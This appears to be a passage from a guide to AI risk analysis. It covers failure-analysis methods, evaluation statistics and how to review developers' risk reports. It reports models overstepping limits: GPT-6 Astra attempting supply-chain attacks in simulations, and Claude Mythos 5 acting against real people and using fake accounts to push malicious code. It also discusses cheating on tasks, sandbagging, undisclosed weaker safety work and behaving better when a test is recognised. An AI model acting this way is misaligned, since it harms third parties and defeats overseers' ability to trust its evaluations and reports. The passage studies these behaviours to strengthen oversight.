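| Fault tree | Works back from the harm through combinations of failures | How often each basic failure happens |
| Event tree | Works forward from a first failure and asks whether each safeguard holds | How often each safeguard fails |
| Layers of protection analysis | Follows one chain from cause to harm and combines the failure rates of its safeguards | How often each safeguard fails, and whether they fail independently |
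| Human reliability analysis | Breaks a routine task into steps and estimates the chance of a mistake at each | How often people make each mistake |
| Markov analysis | Lists the states a system can be in and calculates how long it is likely to stay safe | How often the system moves from one state to another |

A valve maker can find out how often valves stick because thousands of them have been in service for decades. Nobody has a comparable record for filters that block dangerous requests. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well AI safeguards work as severely limited, and some safeguards have no track record in real use. Unlike valves, filters also face attackers who adapt, so a filter that stopped almost everything last month may stop very little once somebody publishes a way round it.

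Koessler and Schuett include none of the five techniques among their ten, mostly for a different reason. They think fault trees and event trees reduce a complicated danger to yes-or-no events in a straight chain. But each half of a bow tie diagram is a tree of this kind, and drawing a tree is useful even if the team can't fill in the numbers. They omit human reliability analysis because, in 2023, no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe if done badly. They say this might change if employees had to oversee a dangerous system, and some now do.

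#### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not require failure rates. It was developed for complex systems, particularly those with software, in which an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The team lists the losses it wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, what actions they can take, and what information they get back.

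For each action, the team asks how it could be unsafe. Somebody might fail to take it, take it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. In one aviation example, the crew does not brake by hand when the automatic brakes are too weak. The team then looks for possible causes, such as a sensor that briefly reports a wheel speed of zero.

In an AI company, one unsafe action would be managers not stopping a test after agents have reached the internet. The team would ask what the managers would know then and who would tell them. At OpenAI in 2026, early warnings did not reach the right people, and STPA is meant to find gaps like this. The technique is slow to learn and carry out, so Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow tie and keeping STPA for the harder problems.

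### Measuring abilities and tendencies

The team can now test the model on the links it has identified. It needs to find out what the model can do when asked, and what it does without being asked. The team should report the test conditions along with the scores, since a result means little unless the reader knows which version was tested, what tools the model had and whether the safeguards were on.

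#### A test of ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026. The report describes a test of the models' abilities on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately leaving a way in. Both OpenAI models solved it. AISI had turned off their cybersecurity safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but doesn't establish what a member of the public could get them to do.

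Even a careful measurement of ability can be very uncertain. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had to decide how to treat attempts in which the model cheated. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of its figures for this model as a robust measurement.

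#### A test of tendency

In September 2026, AISI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol to measure their tendency to take unsanctioned action. The comparison followed an accident at the institute, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to find out whether it would behave in a similar way, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

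*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 100 scenarios written by an AI model. In each scenario, the tested model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge on a specified set of machines. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the network and everyone on it, so the tested model could not reach anything real. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each time, with the tested model's cybersecurity safeguards turned off.

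The researchers then recorded how far each run went towards a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. In the most serious runs, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project outside the challenge. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The older GPT-5.5 never did, although the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ran out of turns before reaching this stage, so a longer test might have given higher rates.

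The researchers also repeated the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to misbehave, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. The most serious behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without that sentence, the model asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It received only an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated that reply as permission. The main caveat is that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

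#### From a score to a risk

The figure of 29.2 per cent estimates how likely GPT-6 Astra is to attack somebody in situations that the researchers chose because they were likely to provoke an attack, with the safeguards meant to prevent it turned off. The usual mistake at this step is to treat such a score as the risk of an attack in ordinary use. To use the figure in a risk analysis, a developer would also need to know how often its own tests resemble these scenarios, how clear its instructions are, and how often its monitoring would stop an attack in time.

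A low score can mislead as well. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers often give a model fewer attempts, weaker tools or less computing time than its eventual users will. Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Most tests examine one model alone, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together. Few tests measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, because researchers would have to compare people who use the model with people who don't, which is slow and expensive.

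### Estimating likelihood and severity

Next, the team estimates a range for how often the harm would happen and how bad it would be, and gives its reasons for each estimate. Where there is no record of past events, the team has to rely on expert judgement, which it can at least collect carefully.

The Delphi technique is the usual way to gather experts' estimates. Experts answer the same questions separately and explain their answers. The organiser shares the explanations without names, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in person, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over two to four rounds. Koessler and Schuett suggest that before training begins, a developer could show experts its plans and ask which dangerous abilities are likely to appear. For short-term questions, the technique is usually more accurate than averaging individual guesses. Koessler and Schuett found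 only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year forecast about mental health care in the United States. The experts in that study were right about 14 of 18 scenarios, but forecasting something that has never happened is harder.

In cross-impact analysis, the team also estimates how likely each event would be if each of the others happened. A computer then uses these estimates to generate possible futures. The simulations can show which events matter most, but they concentrate on likely outcomes and may neglect the catastrophes the team fears most.

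#### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use the model to attack a hospital, as in the earlier example. The model's help would be enough in 2 per cent of cases, the developer's safeguards fail in 10 per cent, and outside barriers fail in 5 per cent. All these figures are invented.

**1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 attacks a year**

That is one successful attack every ten years. But each probability is a guess, and experts could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

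| | All three too high | Central estimate | All three too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's help is enough | 0.0067 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Outside barriers fail | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.0037 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| In other words | One in 270 years | One in ten years | Almost three a year |

The highest result is 729 times the lowest (3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in each direction, and 27 × 27 = 729). A team that reports only "0.1 attacks a year" hides this range, and reporting a single number is the most common mistake here. The team can also use the calculation to see where more work would help. If it could measure the failure rate of its safeguards exactly, the range would shrink from 729-fold to 81-fold.

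The extremes apply only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and a more realistic range is about 45-fold. (This treats a threefold error as equally unusual for each factor, so the combined error is 3 to the power of √3, or about 6.7, in each direction.) But the errors may well be connected, because a team that underestimates attackers will probably be too optimistic about both its own safeguards and the hospital's.

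Multiplying averages can also go wrong when attackers differ. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 are experts, who get past the developer's safeguards 80 per cent of the time and past outside barriers 40 per cent of the time. The other 950 succeed much less often, which keeps the overall averages at 10 and 5 per cent. The expected number of attacks is now about 0.36 a year, more than three times the earlier estimate, because people who get past the safeguards are more likely than average to get past the outside barriers too.

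The team should estimate severity separately. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $10 million, and the tenth costs $5 billion because it spreads to other hospitals. The average is $509 million, which is far from the cost of either kind of attack. The team should report the rare, expensive attack on its own because it accounts for almost all of the expected loss.

#### Current work on quantitative models

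Researchers have begun to do this kind of calculation in earnest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, both appeared in December 2025. As Ziosi and colleagues summarise the method, researchers choose representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, and estimate how much harm would occur without AI. They then use models' scores on standard tests to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the estimates statistically. They have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

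The cybersecurity paper takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and compares human experts' estimates with those of language models. It links the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. A computer runs through the network many times, each time drawing a new value from each estimate's range. This produces a spread of possible outcomes and shows which estimates contribute most to the uncertainty.

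Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) look for the steps that take an attacker the most time or money, and estimate how much AI reduces that time or expense. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt methods from aerospace and nuclear power, tracing paths forwards from a model's abilities and backwards from possible harms.

In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still considered the field "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries. They found no established method for combining test results, usage data, incident reports and studies of human users in one model. Discrimination and other harms to people's rights are hard to quantify. There is also no historical record from which to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system. Cybersecurity is probably the easiest place to start, because attacks are common and victims can often count their losses.

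### Comparing the result with a limit

Other industries set limits on harm itself. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, an operator has to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

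Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of dangerous ability at which developers have said in advance that they will apply stronger measures. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections in response. A capability threshold is easier to check than a limit on harm, but a developer cannot tell from a crossed threshold how often harm will happen, because that also depends on attackers and their targets.

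In the hospital example, suppose the team had set a limit of one successful attack in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. The central estimate is ten times too high, but the lowest one is within the limit. The team must still decide at this step whether the risk is acceptable, even though the range is wide. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to leave a safety margin for such uncertainty, including for weak tests and safeguards that people find ways round, and with any reasonable margin this risk would be unacceptable.

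A developer that compares many risks may use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend it but warn that the result depends on how finely the team divides its risks. If the team split "attacks on hospitals" into ten types, each expected 0.01 times a year, every type could meet the limit for a single risk while hospitals still suffered an attack every ten years on average. Where likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, the team can replace it with vulnerability, meaning how well the existing safeguards would cope if somebody tried to cause the harm.

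Developers should compare a new model's risk with a fixed limit, or at least with a fixed baseline such as the world without AI models. If they consider only how much riskier it is than the previous model, a difference they often call "marginal risk", the total risk can grow unchecked. Suppose a company accepts any model that is no more than 20 per cent riskier than its predecessor. After five generations, the risk could be about two and a half times as high (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5), although every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers use different baselines, including their competitors' models, so the total risk can rise without any single company appearing to have increased it.

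### Recording the result

Most industries keep the results in a risk register, a list of risks that the team updates as it learns more. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the register also include the scope, the assumptions, the methods the team used to find each risk, and a history of changes. The usual mistake is to record the conclusion without the assumptions, so nobody notices when an assumption stops being true.

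An entry for the hospital example might look like this, with all details invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers |
| Scope | Version 3, sold through the company's own servers, with code-running tools |
| Estimate | 0.1 attacks a year, range 0.0037 to 2.7 |
| Weakest assumption | Safeguards fail in 10 per cent of attempts; tested on 200 requests in English only |
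| Limit | 0.01 attacks a year |
| Result | Not acceptable |
| Person responsible | Head of security |
| Reassess if | Attempts exceed 2,000 a year, the model gets new tools, or someone publishes a way round the safeguards |

The last row is worth the extra effort because it turns an assumption into something staff can watch for. Short checklists can help them. For example, an engineer who wants to give a model internet access might have to answer five questions and consult the security team if any answer is yes. Koessler and Schuett warn that employees may fill in long checklists without thinking. They also advise carefully protecting some bow-tie diagrams, since these show a company's safeguards and could help an attacker.

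### When to repeat the analysis

Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that developers should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94 per cent that they should also do so before training it. Koessler and Schuett would also reassess risks before small training runs, the main run, fine-tuning, and tests for dangerous abilities. Including testing looks particularly wise after the incidents of 2026. Their list does not treat internal deployment separately, but developers should, because employees may give a model access to source code and internal systems that customers never see.

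The analysis should not be the same each time, since the team learns different things at each stage.

| When | What is new | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The plans, and results from earlier models | Which dangerous abilities might appear, and could the company contain them? |
| At checkpoints during training | The first measurements of this model | Is it more capable than the team predicted, and are the precautions still adequate? |
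| Before testing dangerous abilities | The design of the test | Could the test itself harm anyone outside? |
| Before internal deployment | The tasks that employees have in mind | What could the model reach or change, and who would notice? |
| Before release | Test results for the safeguards | Who will use the model, and how many will try to misuse it? |
| After an incident or a major change | Evidence of what actually happened | Which assumption was wrong, and where else did the team rely on it? |

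The early rounds can be short. Before training, a team has nothing to test, so it might spend a few days on a bow-tie analysis and a Delphi panel. It can then use its predictions to decide what to measure at the first checkpoint. If the model's abilities exceed the predictions, that is a warning even if they are still below every threshold, because it suggests that the team does not understand how quickly they are growing.

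AISI reassessed the risks after an accident of its own, which it disclosed in August 2026. By 28 September it had published a new test based on what had gone wrong. A developer can also learn from other companies' incidents, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face break-in.

After release, the team can start to replace guesses with counts. If the developer's monitoring found 3,000 attempted hospital attacks in the first year instead of the 1,000 assumed in the register, the central estimate would rise to 0.3 a year, and the entry's rule would require a new analysis.

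## Judging whether a risk analysis supports its conclusion

Someone outside the team that wrote a risk register, such as a company director, a regulator or an insurer, has to decide whether to believe its conclusion. That conclusion can be right even if the analysis behind it is poor. In May 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

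A reviewer has to judge both whether the risk is low and whether the analysis shows that it is. To judge the analysis, the reviewer asks whether the team covered the right hazards, tested the model's full capabilities and gathered evidence relevant to real use. The reviewer also asks who did the work and what the developer withheld.

### Whether the team covered the right hazards

The easiest way to find a gap in a risk analysis is to start from the harm the reviewer fears most and look for every way it could happen. METR did this with Anthropic's argument about automated research. Anthropic had considered AI that could replace researchers entirely, but not AI that would substantially speed up research before then. Such omissions are hard to spot because everything the analysis does say may be correct.

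Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. A reviewer of the earlier rating would have needed to ask how Anthropic would know if the filter stopped working.

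Reviewers should be equally suspicious of the developer's record of past incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its test runs and found three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those runs contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A reviewer given a count of incidents should ask where the company searched and how it knows the search was complete.

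### Whether the testers used the model's full strength

A test of a model's abilities needs tasks that are hard enough, as well as good tools, enough time and no safeguards. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. If a model passes almost every task, the result shows only a minimum level of ability, so a developer can't use it to argue that the model's abilities are limited.

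A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A reviewer with less access can similarly ask the developer to state in writing whether it knows of any reason the tests might understate what the model can do.

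### What clean tests prove

Suppose that a team tests a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If the model's true failure rate is p, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the result supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, but no stronger claim. The true rate may be zero, but a model that fails on average once in a hundred runs would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty.

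Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how much people use the model and how bad a failure would be.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million tasks that the result cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 per cent | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1 |

A developer that relies on tests alone to claim a failure rate of one in a million needs about 3 million runs without a failure. Few teams could complete that many if each run were a long task with realistic tools.

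A short test can miss even common behaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 accident, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If that is the true rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing no such actions.

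The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. A team that runs 100 scenarios five times each can report 500 clean runs and a bound of 0.6 per cent. But if the model does the same thing in every run of a scenario, the team has effectively done only 100 tests, and the bound is 3 per cent.

Finally, the bound covers only conditions like those in the test. Three hundred clean runs in English, with no internet access, are very weak evidence about a model that works in Hindi and can send email. For the bound to cover real use, the team would have to draw its test tasks from the same mix, which it can hardly do for a general-purpose model before anyone has used it.

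### Models that recognise a test

Some models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices, its good test results won't carry over to real use. After the accident with Mythos 5, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have been more aware of being tested, and the scores look the same in both cases.

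Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Of 300 clean runs, only about 30 show how it acts when it thinks the task is real, so the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour in real use is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the model recognises every test, clean runs give no bound, however many there are. Nobody can yet reliably measure the share of tests a model recognises, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

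Records of real use avoid part of this problem because the tasks are real. But they show only the misbehaviour that the developer's monitoring catches, so a reviewer needs to know how often the monitoring misses misbehaviour.

### A direct study of novices in a laboratory

Most evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Frontier models score higher than experts on some of them. This suggests a model might help a beginner make a dangerous virus, but answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it.

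*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose the main measure of success in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

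Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent without it), and they tended to get further through each procedure even when they did not finish. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

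The result surprised subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, who had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others to finish the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

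"No significant difference" is weaker than "no difference", though. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It tested mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Leading models are much more capable now and people have had more practice with them, so the trial can't show that any model released in December 2026 is safe. The researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

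Even so, it improves on guesses based on exam scores. A team working out the path from a model to an epidemic has to estimate how much the model's help matters, and for mid-2025 models the team can now use a measured range. A reviewer reading a claim about "uplift", the extra help a model gives, should ask whether anyone has compared people with and without the model, and which model it was.

### Who did the work

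Most of the evidence in a developer's risk analysis comes from the developer. Its staff know the model best, but they also have reasons to want it released, and small choices can bias a result. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied on a survey of its own employees. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

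A risk analysis can also be biased in how it interprets evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as a sign of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei has said it could have handled the matter better.

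AI models now also do some of the risk analysis. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Anthropic used Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that its wider search had flagged. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without this being disclosed in its output. Reviewers therefore have a reason to ask which parts of an analysis a model produced and who checked them.

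Outside evaluators are the usual remedy, but they may not be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

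The point about access is harder to answer, since only a law requiring developers to admit auditors would settle it. The social ties matter less if the evaluator publishes criticism anyway, as METR has done several times. METR's involvement also led to the discovery of the fourth break-in, though only because Anthropic had to collect transcripts for someone else to read.

### What the developer withheld

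Reviewers often see more than they can publish. In a March 2026 review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public evidence separately from what Anthropic had shared privately. This is good practice because readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing how to speed up AI research would create other risks. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one is right.

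Omissions can also change a report's message. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company treats a doubling as an early warning that AI might start to improve itself dangerously fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed the warning threshold. The public sentence was not false, but readers could not have inferred this from it.

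Reviewers should find out who could change or block an outside evaluation. Akinai (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it could not veto the risk analysis they published. In the November assessments, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material.

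### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In its August report, Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". The rating covered models that existed on 15 July 2026, including the unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily. In February the company had rated the risk "very low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

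Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It thinks severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all situations is very unlikely, based partly on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its tests of their behaviour. If a model were misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic expects that its monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in most cases.

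Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predate the October agreement, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which altered their conclusions.

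Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the training. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan against its developer is fairly safe even if it is disposed to try.

But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

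The doubt about detection is the most damaging of these criticisms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model's risk is high. A good method would report "low" for 95 per cent of low-risk models and only 10 per cent of high-risk ones, so a "low" rating would reduce the suspicion to about 1 per cent. A poor method might report "low" for the same share of low-risk models but also for 80 per cent of high-risk ones. Its "low" rating would leave the suspicion at almost 9 per cent, so the reviewer would learn very little from it.

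METR's main reason for agreeing also won't hold indefinitely. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, each more capable model weakens the case, and Anthropic can't apply its July rating to a successor without new evidence. When an analysis concludes that risk is low, a reviewer should ask which of its reasons would still hold for a much more capable model.

### What should follow from weak evidence

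People draw opposite conclusions when an analysis can't show that a risk is low. Some want more caution, arguing that doubt should count against the developer because it creates the risk and controls most of the evidence. Others, such as Frazier, think that weak evidence doesn't justify rules on frontier AI.

Both sides can cite the laboratory trial. A sceptic can say that models of that generation turned out to give novices little help, so the developers who added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 were guarding against a danger that barely existed. A supporter of caution can answer that nobody knew this at the time, that the trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect, and that the models have improved faster than researchers can repeat an eight-week experiment.

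Both positions give bad results if applied without exception. If weak evidence of harm blocked every rule, the developer that tested least would be the hardest to regulate. Requiring strong evidence of safety would prevent all releases, because no company can run 3 million independent tests for each harm it can imagine. People who want to ban the most powerful systems may accept that result, but they should argue for the ban openly instead of presenting it as a standard of evidence.

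Knowing why the evidence is weak helps a reviewer judge a risk analysis. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that science has not solved from organisations' failures to follow existing good practice. Measuring how often a model recognises a test is an unsolved problem, but a developer that counts a missing survey answer as a "no" could have done better, so a reviewer can fairly send that analysis back.

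How much evidence a rule needs also depends on what would be lost if the danger turned out not to exist. Requiring a developer to repeat the novice trial with current models, or to show an evaluator the unredacted data, is a small burden, so a plausible risk is enough to justify it. A long delay to a useful model is a much larger burden and needs a stronger case, unless the harm it is meant to prevent would be irreversible. METR's findings gave little reason to withdraw the models that Anthropic had in July 2026, but good reason to demand better evidence before it built much stronger ones.

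## Turning risk findings into design and release decisions

A developer that finds a risk too high has to change how it trains the model, what the model can access, who may use it, or its plans for release. An early change can remove a danger from the model itself, while a late one mostly keeps people away from a danger that is still there. Late changes are tempting because they are usually quicker and cheaper.

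### From a finding to a decision

Somebody first has to report the finding in a form others can act on, such as "the filter fails in 10 per cent of attempts" rather than "the filter needs work". One named person takes charge of it and lists the options, with the cost and expected effect of each. The team makes a change and tests the changed system. A manager with the power to stop the project then decides whether the residual risk (what remains after all safeguards) is acceptable. If it isn't, the team goes back to the list of options.

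Businesses commonly respond to a risk by accepting it or by transferring it to somebody else, for example by buying insurance. Ziosi and colleagues do not count either response as mitigation, because neither reduces the harm.

The loop can fail at any step. At OpenAI in May 2026, it failed at the first step because early warnings didn't reach the right managers. The choice of owner can also determine the outcome in advance. The invented risk register for attacks on hospitals listed the head of security as the owner. That person can order a better filter but probably can't tell another department to remove data from the next training run, so the company will most likely get a filter. The owner needs authority over all the options, or quick access to someone who has it.

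The new test should do more than repeat the old one. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the benchmark its agents had been attempting and planted tempting targets, or "honeypots", in the surrounding infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, which used different scenarios, Astra attempted the most serious kind of attack more than four times as often as Sol.

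Both results can be correct, because a model may reliably avoid one kind of trap and still overstep in a situation that looks different. OpenAI's test shows that Astra behaves well in circumstances like those of July, but a manager deciding on the residual risk also needs tests written by people who had no part in the fix.

### What aircraft designers do first

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, and wants a government body modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to be able to block or reverse a model's release. But much of the safety work on an aircraft happens during design, before it is built and tested.

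Designers begin by asking how each function of the aircraft could fail and what would happen then. They divide the limit for the worst failures, one in a billion flight hours, among the parts before anyone builds them. As a simplified illustration, suppose that pilots lose control only if two independent hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and that each fails with probability p:

**p × p = 10⁻⁹, so p ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵**

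Each system is then allowed to fail about once in 30,000 flight hours, and that limit goes into the supplier's specification. The supplier designs and tests its part to meet the limit, and the designers combine the results to check the whole aircraft. They also look for anything that could disable both systems at once, such as debris from a burst engine cutting two pipes that run side by side. If they find such a risk, they change the design before the aircraft is built, for example by moving one of the pipes.

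Training a neural network has no equivalent of that drawing. The developer chooses the model's size, its data and what to reward, and training then sets billions of parameters, none of which has an assigned function. Nobody can specify a failure rate for whatever part of the model handles information about hospital networks, order a safer version of that part from another supplier, or assume that two parts fail independently. A developer can set a requirement for the whole model, such as trying to leave its test environment in fewer than one run in 10,000. But the developer can check this only after training, and by the rule for clean tests would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure.

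The aviation method works much better for the systems around the model, which are ordinary engineering. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. In 2026, OpenAI adopted a similar network rule that breaking into one workload or supporting service must not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks. An engineer can check a network plan against that rule before any model runs on the network. Developers can therefore set requirements for containment, filters and monitoring in advance, and when choosing them should assume that the model may behave badly.

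### Changing what the company trains

#### Not training, or not yet

If a company cancels a model before building it, nobody can misuse or steal it, but the model's benefits are also lost and the company still pays for idle staff and chips. A pause sacrifices less than cancelling, but its usefulness depends on the work the company does during it.

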